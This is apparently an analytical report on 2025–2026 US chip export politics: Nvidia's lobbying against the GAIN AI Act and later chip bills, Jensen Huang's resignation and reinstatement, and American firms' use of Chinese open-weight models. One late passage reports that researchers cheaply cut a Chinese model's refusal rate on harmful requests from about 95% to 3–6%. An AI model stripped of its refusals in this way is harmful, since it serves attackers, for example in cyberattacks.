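Huang went to Washington on 3 December and met Trump, then Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang meets behind closed doors with Trump, then Republican senators* (Brown, 2025) quotes him as saying that American companies should have "the best and the most and first", which was close to the principle of the GAIN AI Act, the bill Nvidia was fighting. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican on the committee, skipped the meeting because he did not consider Huang an objective source. Warren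 complained that Huang was lobbying Republicans in secret. Within days, congressional negotiators had left the Act out of the defence bill.

On 8 December Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China, with the US government taking 25% of the sales. This was a much larger concession than allowing sales of the H20. Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) calls the H200 Nvidia's second-best AI chip, and its processing performance is more than three times the GAIN AI Act's threshold.

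The Commerce Department carried out the decision in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusing licences for such chips with case-by-case review. An exporter must certify that the United States has enough of the chip and that making more for China will not divert factory capacity from American customers. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it must also certify that the exports will not delay American orders. Covington (2026) explains that laboratories in the United States must test the chips before export, and that Trump imposed a 25% import duty on similar chips that do not go towards building up American industry. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they must enter the United States for testing, and the duty applies when they do.

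These conditions resemble those in the bill that Congress had just dropped. But American buyers get no notice of a sale and no right to claim the chips, so they depend on officials to check what Nvidia certifies. Commerce can also change the rule without Congress, which would have had to pass a new law to repeal the GAIN AI Act. The rule covers sales to China and Macau, so it gave Microsoft and Amazon no exemption for their data centres elsewhere.

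Nvidia's victory was worth less than it looked, because China might not buy its chips. Reuters noted that Beijing had told companies not to use American technology. When Commerce published the January rule, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) cited Sacks's comment that China was rejecting the H200.

### Why the buyers' weight did not count

In 2025, Amazon spent $17.89 million on federal lobbying, Microsoft $9.36 million and Nvidia $4.9 million, according to *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*. The two chip buyers together outspent Nvidia by more than five to one, but they also lobby on taxes, government contracts, competition law and much else, while Nvidia's disclosures are mostly about chips and AI. Nobody outside the companies knows how much each side spent on this bill.

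Nvidia also had more at stake. The bill threatened its access to one of the world's largest markets, while offering Microsoft and Amazon slightly better access to chips and easier licensing abroad. The buyers also had a reason for restraint, because Nvidia decides whose orders to fill first in a shortage. Amazon supported the bill only in private, perhaps to avoid offending Nvidia, although Microsoft was willing to offend it.

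The White House probably mattered more than either side's lobbying budget. Nvidia's spending peaked in the quarter before the Senate passed the bill, so Nvidia had not persuaded the Senate by spending more. The bill failed later, when negotiators needed a reason to keep a provision that only one chamber had passed and that the president's advisers opposed. Huang had unusually good access to Trump. The Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence, lists a $1 million dinner, places on presidential trips and a donation to the new White House ballroom. But the administration had its own reasons to agree with him. Sacks wanted American chips to dominate world markets, Trump was negotiating a trade deal with China, and the Treasury would receive a share of the sales.

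In 1990, American trade negotiators told chip makers and computer makers to settle their differences and bring back a joint proposal. In 2025, the White House sided with Nvidia, so the company had no need to offer its customers a compromise.

### If chips became plentiful

Suppose Nvidia can make 100,000 chips in a quarter and American customers want 80,000. Under the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia could fill every American order, certify that it had no backlog and seek a licence to sell the other 20,000 to China. American buyers would get no more chips than they would have without the law. A complete ban on sales to China would help them more, because Nvidia might cut its prices at home to sell the remaining chips. During a surplus, a buyer who wanted cheap chips would lose interest in the GAIN AI Act but might still support a ban.

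Security advocates would also want a stricter law, because this one would stop limiting exports just when the most chips were available to export. Some of the bill's supporters in Congress had already turned to the SAFE Act, which would require Commerce to refuse licences for chips more powerful than those then allowed. Anthropic also supports export limits beyond this bill. It left a trade group in September 2026 because the group opposed three other chip bills, according to Axios' *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips* (2026).

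The exemption for trusted companies would still be valuable to Microsoft and Amazon if chips were plentiful, because without it they would need licences for some foreign data centres. Their support might therefore outlast the shortage. Microsoft gave some evidence of this when it backed the bill in late 2025, shortly after Hood had told investors that chips were not its constraint. The idea has yet to be fully tested, because demand has shown little sign of falling. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89 billion for the quarter that ended in July 2026, more than double the figure a year earlier.

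## Four chip export bills and the 2027 defence bill

In December 2025, congressional negotiators left the GAIN AI Act out of the annual defence bill after Nvidia and the White House had opposed it. A year later, congressional leaders were preparing to put three more chip measures into the next bill. Nvidia had lobbied against these too, along with trade groups that represent the major AI companies. But in November 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, briefly lost his job over a spy scandal that turned many Republicans against the company.

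### What each bill would do

By mid-November lawmakers were pressing for at least four chip bills, according to *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026), a Reuters report in The Korea Times. Each bill would impose costs mainly on a different stage of the supply chain.

| Bill | Main effect | Stage it burdens | Firms that would pay most |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of the best chips to China for a time and lets Congress block other licences | Chip design | Nvidia and AMD |
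| Chip Security Act | Makes companies track advanced chips sold abroad | Chip sales | Nvidia, AMD and their foreign customers |
| Match Act | Presses allies to restrict chipmaking equipment | Chipmaking equipment | ASML and Tokyo Electron |
| Remote Access Security Act | Lets the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting advanced chips abroad | Cloud computing | Data-centre owners with Chinese customers |

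Senator Jim Banks, who also led the GAIN AI Act, championed the AI Overwatch Act. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bill's terms as of early December. The bill would bar Nvidia and its competitors from selling Blackwell-class chips to China or other countries of concern for at least a year and a half. These chips are a generation newer than the H200, which Commerce has considered for export case by case since January. The bill would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

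The ban would cost Nvidia little at first. Mills (2026) points out in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that existing rules already stop Blackwell chips from going directly to China. Sales of the H200 in China brought in less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and the company has since stopped selling it there. Less advanced chips earned $2.4 billion in China in the latest quarter, compared with the $89 billion of data-centre revenue that Nvidia reported for the quarter to July.

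Nvidia's larger loss would be the chance of a policy change. Trump opened the Chinese market to the H200 with an announcement, and the Act would stop him from doing the same for Blackwell until the ban ended. This fits the prediction that a chip seller in a shortage cares mostly about future customers. American chip buyers would gain little, because Nvidia already can't sell these chips to China and the ban would free none for them. Microsoft and Amazon therefore had less reason to support it than to support the GAIN AI Act.

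Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act covers chips after they leave the United States. It would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring, and exporters would have to report diverted or tampered-with chips. Tracking costs money, but a chip designer might lose more in sales if smuggling stopped. At about $25,000 each, the 660,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch AI's smuggling estimate would be worth $16.5 billion. Nvidia would have lost far less than that from better enforcement, because in a shortage it could have sold most of the chips to other buyers.

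Senator Pete Ricketts, a Republican, introduced the Match Act with the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, and one more senator from each party. The bill would have the Commerce and State departments work with allied countries to stop manufacturers in China and other adversaries from getting chipmaking equipment. Allies would have 150 days to align their controls with American ones. If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' equipment.

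ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Part of its business there is maintaining machines it has already sold, so a ban on servicing would hurt it even without new orders. The earlier version of the bill would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it to require American permission instead.

American toolmakers might gain from the Match Act, since they already face American controls that their foreign competitors can partly avoid. Nvidia might gain too. Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, presumably needs more chip factories in China to grow, and the Act would make those factories harder to equip.

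The Remote Access Security Act would affect cloud companies by giving Commerce powers over the rental of remote access to chips. Commerce's remote-access rule of November 2026 instead controls the chips that go into data centres with Chinese customers.

Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents 4,000 of its 10,000 chips to a Chinese developer. If it had to end that contract, it would lose 40% of its rent until it found another customer. In a chip shortage, that might take only days, and the new customer might well be an American developer. The owner's loss therefore depends on how scarce chips are, as does a chip seller's loss under an export ban. Reuters reported in November that Chinese AI companies were trying to rent more computing power abroad because they feared new restrictions, so some owners may have gained customers for a while.

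By December the AI Overwatch Act also included remote-access language backed by Senator Dave McCormick. Congressional leaders were then working with three bills for the defence package, and the Remote Access Security Act was no longer a separate item.

### Who opposed them

On 3 September, trade groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council asked congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council's members include Nvidia and AMD, but also OpenAI and Google. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) quotes the groups as saying that even the impression of growing government control over American technology would do harm by reinforcing a belief abroad that American products "cannot be trusted". They also argued that the Match Act would hurt American diplomacy.

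The prediction that closed-model developers will support limits on chip exports assumes that those limits would give them more chips. Neither location tracking nor controls on toolmakers would soon do that for an American developer, so OpenAI's and Google's membership may not contradict the prediction. Both companies also have foreign customers who might object to tracking. Moreover, a trade group's letter is weak evidence about any one member. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), for example, defended the 1986 agreement on minimum chip prices although IBM, a leading member, bought large numbers of chips.

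Anthropic was the notable exception to the industry's opposition, according to Roll Call, which credits Axios. It had left a trade group that month over three chip bills. The prospect of getting more chips explains Anthropic's position here less well than it explained its position on the GAIN AI Act. Its stated fear of advanced Chinese AI is a better explanation, although weaker Chinese competitors would also help its business.

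The Dutch government objected to the Match Act on ASML's behalf. A Dutch company has few voters in any American congressional district, but its government can turn a bill into a diplomatic problem. This may help explain why negotiators softened the servicing rules, though Tokyo Electron and Chinese customers also had reasons to want that change.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represents companies in many industries, had priorities other than chip export controls. Its *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026), sent to the leaders of both Armed Services committees on 6 October, highlights six areas of support: military purchasing, intellectual property, cybersecurity, data centres in orbit, export finance and organised retail crime. The Chamber praised the retail-crime language in the managers' amendment, a package of additions to the Senate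 bill that also carried the chip measures.

The first changes the Chamber requested concerned share buybacks by defence contractors and the Pentagon's rights to contractors' technical data. These priorities fit the prediction that most business users stay out of disputes over chip exports. A retailer probably loses more to cargo theft than it would to a ban on selling Blackwell chips to China.

### Lobbying through the chip association and the White House

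Nvidia lobbied through the SIA as well as through its own lobbyists. In December 2026, CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* reported that the company's general counsel, Tim Teter, had helped run a lobbying effort of nearly $10.5 million to persuade federal lawmakers to preserve the industry's ability to sell technology to China. Teter, a longtime SIA board member, helped direct the association's lobbying. He also oversaw Nvidia's government affairs team, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang's 'pitbull' lawyer ran $10 million lobbying campaign* (2026). People who spoke to CBS News said he talked to government officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, several times a day.

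The sum is more than twice the $4.95 million that Nvidia spent on federal lobbying in 2025, so someone looking only at Nvidia's filings could miss a lot of spending. The comparison does not show what the effort cost Nvidia, because the two figures may cover different periods and other chip companies also fund the SIA. The SIA's filings report what the association spent on lobbying, but not which board member influenced its priorities.

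In 1985, IBM used its place in the SIA to get the association to drop a threat of import limits from its demands. Teter's role suggests that a member can also use an association to promote a policy. This benefits the member with the most at stake, because other companies share the cost and the request appears to come from the whole industry.

In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD also stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials, according to Mills, who relays a Politico report of 29 September. They wanted the administration to get lawmakers to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defence bill, including the AI Overwatch Act. A week before the report, Huang and AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, had attended a state dinner for the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Huang was due back at the White House on 29 September to discuss AI with Trump and the Speaker of the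 House, Mike Johnson.

The companies argued that broad restrictions would make China develop its own chips faster. Market forecasts give this some support. The research firm Bernstein expected Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market to fall from about 40% in 2025 to about 8% by the end of 2026, while Huawei's rose to about 50%. But Nvidia was losing customers even though Washington had loosened its limits on the H200 that year. Beijing had been steering Chinese companies towards domestic suppliers, and might well continue even if Congress rejected all the bills.

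### Huang's resignation and return

The American government suspects that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought chips from Nvidia, helped China obtain restricted chips.

Congress reacted within days. Johnson had been due to meet Huang at the White House six weeks earlier, but on 12 November he said there was "a developing consensus" on limiting chip exports to China and that he favoured limits himself. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reported that senior Democrats on two committees opened an investigation into the administration's dealings with Nvidia the same day. Lawmakers also criticised Lutnick because the administration had refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist.

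By 24 November, many Republicans were signalling that tighter export controls were coming, possibly with enough votes to override a presidential veto. Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* quotes Senator Kevin Cramer, a Republican on the Banking Committee. He predicted that Elizabeth Warren and several of the committee's Republicans would "put the screws to these people" even if pressure from Trump weakened Republicans' interest in the subject.

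Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, ruled out Huang's return on 18 November, but five days later the company announced that Huang was chief executive again, less than two weeks after his resignation. The board voted unanimously, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*. Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia’s Board Reinstates Jensen Huang As CEO In Surprise Move* that the directors said input from "senior levels" of the American government had left them confident that his return posed no national security risk.

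Huang was still on good terms with the White House. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, report that Trump called Huang twice while he was out of the job. Vice President JD Vance offered to have administration officials reassure the board. In 2025, that kind of support had been enough to protect Nvidia in Congress.

On 3 December Huang testified before the Senate Banking Committee, two days after House lawmakers had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said, "We are here today because our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. Ricketts questioned his credibility and called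 for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. The committee authorised a subpoena for Lutnick in case he failed to appear on 17 December.

Huang's written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), was conciliatory. He still argued that the world should build its AI on American technology, but added that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's responsibility is to comply. He listed a new chief compliance officer, a new board committee on export controls and software called Fleet Intelligence that helps detect smuggling. He also wrote that America should always get the most advanced chips first. Banks was unimpressed and told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight the GAIN AI Act, "and now you're saying you're for it?"

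Three days before the hearing, Nvidia had announced that foreign neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, would have to use Fleet Intelligence. The software can track chips for audits by the American government. Nvidia's requirement is close to what the Chip Security Act would mandate, and it weakens the trade groups' argument that tracking would damage foreign customers' trust. If Nvidia believed that tracking would drive away many customers, it probably would not have required the software before Congress acted. The company may also have hoped that a voluntary system would persuade Congress to pass a milder law.

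### Why the veto failed so quickly

Scott signalled his support for the chip bills on the day of the hearing. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026), reported that this was the first time he had done so. Faisal writes that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the defence bill. Huang had resigned only about three weeks before the hearing.

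But Nvidia had been losing support in Congress for months before the scandal. In March the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three chip measures to the defence bill, and by September Senate Republicans had agreed to put the bills in the managers' amendment.

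Until November, Nvidia could still hope that a few powerful people would remove the measures at the end, as they had removed the GAIN AI Act. Blocking a law this way takes little lobbying, because a company needs to persuade only a president, a committee chairman or a handful of negotiators, but it is also fragile. Once Johnson and Scott supported new limits, Nvidia had no broad group of legislators to rely on instead. A company that had persuaded most of the relevant committees would have been safer, because many more legislators would have had to change their minds after a scandal.

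The November elections may also have contributed. Cramer called Warren the committee's chairman although she was still its senior Democrat, presumably because he was looking ahead to the new Congress. Republicans who expected her to run the committee had a reason to pass their own version of the controls first. The scandal and the elections came so close together that their effects are hard to separate.

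Nvidia also had less to defend than in 2025. It had told investors to expect no revenue from China, so an expensive fight to save that market would have been harder to justify. A company might therefore lose more slowly than Nvidia did if a law threatened a large part of its current income.

The pressure that defeated Nvidia in 2026 came mainly from legislators concerned about China, not from a rival business coalition. Most of the organised industry was on Nvidia's side. By contrast, computer makers had needed their own organisation to get rid of the chip price floors of 1986, and it took them years. Companies still had some influence over the details after losing the main argument, as the softer servicing rules for ASML show.

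### The position on 4 December 2026

None of the bills was law. The House had passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with one that had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee. House and Senate leaders later agreed to include the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act in a joint text, and Scott approved this on 3 December.

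The leaders had not yet released that text, so negotiators could still remove the chip measures. According to Faisal, Bloomberg reported that the leaders could release it within days. Both chambers would then have to pass it and send it to Trump, who could not veto the chip measures without rejecting the whole defence bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, or 290 votes in the House if every member votes. That is 74 more than the House version received in July, although the final defence bill usually attracts support from both parties.

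## American companies that use Chinese open-weight models

Business users mostly stayed out of the disputes over chip exports. They spoke up in July 2026, when reports suggested that the Trump administration might stop American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 startups wrote to the White House before the government had restricted anything, six days after Moonshot AI, a Beijing developer, launched the model that caused the alarm. American computer makers were slower in the 1980s, when they took almost three years to set up their own lobby against high chip prices.

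### Why companies use Chinese models

Developers charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three quarters of a word. Gordon (2026), in *China’s Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs*, reports that a million tokens of output cost $50 from Anthropic's Fable 5 in July, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and $0.87 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro. Part of the gap exists because Anthropic's price has to cover the cost of developing the model, while a business that downloads an open-weight model pays only for chips and electricity. Chinese developers also accept low profits to win customers.

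Switching to Chinese models can save American companies a lot of money. Coinbase's chief executive says the cryptocurrency exchange halved its AI spending by moving more employees to Chinese models. Startmag reports that Lindy, a Californian startup, moved all its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek and expected to save millions of dollars within months.

Businesses can also adapt an open-weight model to their own data and run it on servers they control. A hospital, for example, can keep patient records inside its own network. A government order to the developer cannot switch off a model that a customer has already downloaded. This advantage became clearer after Fable 5's eighteen-day shutdown in June. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2 within days of the shutdown order and wrote in a post that nobody should be able to withdraw advanced AI at any moment.

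Chinese models are also good enough for much of the work. DoorDash's technology chief said that it gave "lower-level work" to Moonshot's Kimi and got better quality for less money. Fortune (2026) reports that DoorDash planned to keep its most sensitive tasks with an American provider. Companies that wanted an open-weight model had few good American options. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that the best American one ranked tenth, behind six Chinese models, in the latest independent ranking that two House committees reviewed for a November report.

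It is harder to say how common the practice is. In one week of July, Chinese models processed 57% of the tokens that American firms used on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. But OpenRouter attracts programmers who compare prices, and tokens are a poor measure of spending. If the Chinese models' tokens had cost $3 per million on average and the others $30, Chinese models would have accounted for only about 12% of spending.

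### What Kimi K3 changed

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and released the weights on 27 July. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 ranked behind Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of every other model tested, according to Roo, a technology newsletter. Many observers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expected a Chinese developer to need at least another six months to get that close.

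*The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that investors reacted to both K3 and the earlier DeepSeek R1, but that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens. The Decoder puts K3's cost at about $0.94 per task, similar to GPT-5.6 Sol and half that of Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

K3 affected developers and business users differently. Startups looking for the lowest price could already use GLM and DeepSeek. But K3 threatened Anthropic and OpenAI in a new way, because it competed with the expensive models whose revenue funds their research.

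K3 is free to download, but running it takes expensive hardware. The weights take up 1.56 terabytes (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*), and an Nvidia H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a startup would need at least 20 chips just to hold the model. At $25,000 each, they would cost $500,000. Most startups will presumably pay a cloud company to run K3 for them. But K3's licence restricts commercial hosting above $20 million a year in revenue, so a large host may need a separate agreement with Moonshot.

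### What Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor's maker run

The best evidence about individual companies comes from the same House investigation. The Republican chairmen of the Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China opened it in April 2026 with letters to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They added DoorDash in July. All three companies supplied documents and briefed staff, and the chairmen published their findings on 20 November.

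Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. Another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). Airbnb had earlier told Fortune that it used only "a limited number" of Chinese models.

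DoorDash's engineers downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. The company deployed 25 families of Chinese models and spent at least $5,000 on computing and operation for each. That is at least $125,000 in total, a small sum for a company of DoorDash's size, though the total could be far higher.

DoorDash told the committees that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately. It had a reason to reassure lawmakers that it could stop using Chinese models, but its answer makes sense because a company can often send the same request to a different model with little new code. Switching is harder when engineers have trained a model on company data or built other software around its particular behaviour.

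Anysphere built Composer 2, its flagship coding model, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot and sold it under its own name. The public found out only after an independent developer identified the base model, so customers who had thought Composer 2 was entirely American were mistaken.

The chairmen compared American companies' use of Chinese models with the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment among small American phone companies, which happened despite an early warning from Congress. Removing the equipment later required a $5 billion federal programme. In the foreword to their report, published by the House Homeland Security Committee, they argued that models could be worse, because a company can download one, rename it and pass it on inside other products. They have a good point about tracing models, as Composer 2 illustrates, but the comparison is weaker on the cost of removal.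 Replacing a model doesn't require removing equipment from phone masts, and DoorDash expected most replacements to be quick.

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had paid Chinese developers nothing, so banning their use of the models would not have directly reduced those developers' revenue. The chairmen worried that companies would come to depend on free models and that developers could then start charging them. They pointed to new licences that require some large users to negotiate separate agreements, and to reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. A company can keep running the version it has already downloaded, but that version will fall behind newer ones.

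### What a ban would cost a startup

Suppose a coding startup generates two billion tokens of output a month. It has monthly sales of $150,000 and costs of $100,000 apart from AI. Using the July prices and ignoring the smaller charge for input, its results would be:

| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly model bill | Monthly profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | $50 | $100,000 | −$50,000 |
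| Kimi K3 | $15 | $30,000 | $20,000 |
| GLM-5.2 | $4.40 | $8,800 | $41,200 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $0.87 | $1,740 | $48,260 |

If a ban forced the startup to switch from GLM-5.2 to Fable 5, its model bill would rise more than elevenfold and it would lose money. Suhail Doshi, founder of the startup Particle, had such cases in mind when he predicted "hundreds of companies that instantly die". The Next Web's *A Chinese model split Silicon Valley. Now the startups are fighting back* reports that he also said a ban would be great for Anthropic.

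But most startups would not have to buy the most expensive American model. The Decoder compares K3's price with that of Western mid-range models such as Anthropic's Sonnet 5. If the startup moved to an American model at about $15, its profit would fall by about half, to $20,000 a month. Another startup with the same sales but $125,000 of other costs would go from a profit of $16,200 to a loss of $5,000. A ban would therefore be most dangerous to startups with already thin margins.

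The price per token can also exaggerate the savings, because models use different numbers of tokens for the same job. If GLM-5.2 needed three times as many tokens as the American replacement, its monthly bill would be $26,400, and the ban would add only $3,600. A company considering a switch should compare the cost of finished tasks, including the time employees spend correcting mistakes.

Switching also has one-off costs. If two engineers who each cost $15,000 a month spent six months replacing a customised model, the startup would pay $180,000, which is more than four months of the profit it made with GLM-5.2.

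### Two letters in three days

On 22 July the newly formed Little Tech Association sent its letter to President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science adviser Michael Kratsios. The letter's signatories included the startup investor Y Combinator and the privacy company Proton. HSToday's *Startup Founders Urge Trump Not to Shut Off Chinese Open Weight AI*, citing Politico, calls the letter the first coordinated effort by the wider startup community in this debate.

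The startups wanted to keep using open models from anywhere in the world. They argued that a ban would not stop Chinese models from spreading abroad and would only raise costs for Americans. According to the letter, which Sina's *近200家美国公司跪求特朗普* (2026) published in Chinese translation, nearly half the companies that responded to a recent survey of Y Combinator founders ran most of their production work on open-weight models. That figure includes non-Chinese models.

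They also accepted that federal agencies could apply stricter rules to models from adversary countries when buying systems for government, national security or critical infrastructure, and that companies hosting the largest models could check their customers and keep logs. But they argued that a startup that adapted published weights and ran them in the United States should not face stricter rules just because the developer was Chinese. The association's director, Harry Godfrey, asked officials to use "a scalpel rather than a sledgehammer".

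Microsoft and Nvidia led the second letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which followed on 24 July. It was broader and less specific than the first, and never mentioned China (Shepard, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*).

| | Little Tech Association | Open Weights and American AI Leadership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Signatories | Nearly 200, mostly startups | 25 at launch, more than 270 by 3 August |
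| Main request | No general ban on Chinese open-weight models | No premature restrictions on open models; more computing power and shared training resources |
| Government purchasing | Accepts stricter rules | Does not discuss them |
| Distillation | Supports measures against large-scale extraction without consent | Supports targeted action against unlawful extraction, but defends the technique |
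| What signatories could lose from a ban | Cheap models and control over them | Varies: chip sales, cloud business, cheap models or freedom to release their own |

Nvidia's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) launched with 25 signatories, including Meta, IBM, Mistral and Y Combinator, but not OpenAI, Google, Amazon, SpaceX or Anthropic. OpenAI signed by the next day, and Google joined over the weekend. PPC Land counted 77 names a few days later, including SpaceX. Amazon, Anthropic's largest investor, had signed by 28 July, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026).

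As of 3 August, the official page, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists all of them as signatories except Anthropic, with xAI listed under its owner, SpaceX. DoorDash and Coinbase also signed. Airbnb and Anysphere did not, perhaps because the House was already investigating them, although DoorDash signed while under the same investigation.

Most signatories were technology companies. Few hospitals, banks or retailers signed. Walmart and Intuit, which both have many lobbyists working on AI, did not sign. This fits the prediction that business users oppose limits on foreign models mainly when models are a large part of their costs.

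The startups' speed fits the theory less well, since the 1980s chip dispute suggested that users would organise only after a control had hurt them. The startups may have moved sooner because a letter costs much less than a full lobbying campaign, and because investors can partly solve the collective action problem. If an investor owns 5% of each of 1,000 startups, and a ban would cost each startup $150,000, the investor stands to lose $7.5 million. Lowering the chance of a ban by one percentage point would be worth $75,000 to the investor, which is enough to organise a letter but not to fund a $500,000 campaign. Each startup would gain at most $1,500 from the same effort.

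### Why Nvidia and the cloud companies joined the users

Nvidia led one of the letters, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, used his first post on X to promote it. Trade theory suggested that chip sellers would mostly stay out of disputes over foreign models, on the assumption that they neither make nor buy models. But models and chips are complements. People who use more of one usually need more of the other, so a cheaper model can increase demand for chips.

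Cheaper models will increase demand for chips only if people use AI much more. Suppose that computing accounts for 40% of Fable 5's price, so $40,000 of the coding startup's $100,000 bill goes to computing. If the startup switches to GLM-5.2 and its whole $8,800 bill goes to computing, its use of AI must grow to about four and a half times its current level to keep its spending on computing the same. Investors evidently doubted that use would grow that much. Gordon reports that Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value after K3's launch. Huang argued that cheaper models would widen the use of AI and increase demand for chips.

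A ban would also leave Nvidia more dependent on a few large customers. When hundreds of companies run their own models, they need chips or rented computing time. If Anthropic and OpenAI supplied most of the market, they and their cloud providers would have more power to bargain over price or develop their own chips.

Microsoft and Amazon earn money from closed models, but they also rent out the computers that run open ones. Suppose a customer pays $100 to use a closed model through a cloud company, and the developer takes $60. If the customer switches to an open-weight model that costs $50, the cloud company may keep all $50, up from $40, while the customer saves half. This calculation ignores the cost of computing, and the licence for Moonshot's K3 might require a large host to share some revenue with Moonshot.

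Cloud companies also buy models for their own products. In *Cotton to Lutnick* (2026), Senator Tom Cotton complained that Microsoft was considering DeepSeek for Copilot Cowork, part of its office software. Even if Microsoft never used DeepSeek, having an alternative would help it negotiate with OpenAI. Amazon's position was more awkward because a ban could increase the value of its stake in Anthropic. It evidently thought the letter was worth signing anyway, though it gave up almost nothing by doing so.

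Meta and Mistral had a different concern because they publish open-weight models themselves. A ban on Chinese models could remove competitors, but officials might later extend the restrictions to all open-weight models. The letter protected Meta's and Mistral's products by defending open weights without mentioning China.

The same wording made it easier for OpenAI and Google to sign, because neither had to say that Americans should be free to use K3. The letter also distinguished ordinary distillation from unlawful extraction, so OpenAI could sign it and keep accusing Chinese developers of copying its models. OpenAI's signature is therefore weak evidence that it opposed a ban on Chinese models.

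### The developers' case

On 27 July, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worried instead that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, and that people would misuse powerful models for cyberattacks or biological weapons.

Amodei argued that whether American businesses used Chinese models made no difference to the first risk, because the most dangerous model might be a secret military one that nobody could download. He asked the government to stop sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against industrial-scale distillation, which lets a developer build a better model than its chips would otherwise allow.

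On the second risk, Amodei argued that open-weight models can be more dangerous than closed ones because developers cannot monitor their use or withdraw them after release. But banning American businesses from using them would do little to reduce that danger, since criminals would ignore the ban. He wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

In September, an American developer reported that the newest model from Zhipu, the Chinese company also known as Z.ai, could build complete cyberattack tools without help. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Bot Mutiny reports that researchers needed about $4,400 to cut the Zhipu model's refusal rate for harmful requests from roughly 95% to 3–6%.

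The companies behind the second letter argued that defenders also need open models, which they can inspect, search for weaknesses and run on private networks. Amodei doubted that defenders would always benefit more than attackers. In biology, for instance, an attacker might make a dangerous virus quickly, while a vaccine takes years. Whether defenders benefit more may well depend on the field. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, so an advanced model could help it more than it could help a hospital facing a new disease.

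Mandatory testing would be hard to apply to Chinese models. Amodei acknowledged that it would have to be global and that Beijing would need to take part. If the United States required tests and Moonshot refused them, American officials could only ban companies from using the model, which by Amodei's argument would not stop attackers from downloading it. Pre-release testing would therefore reduce the risk from attackers much more if China agreed to it.

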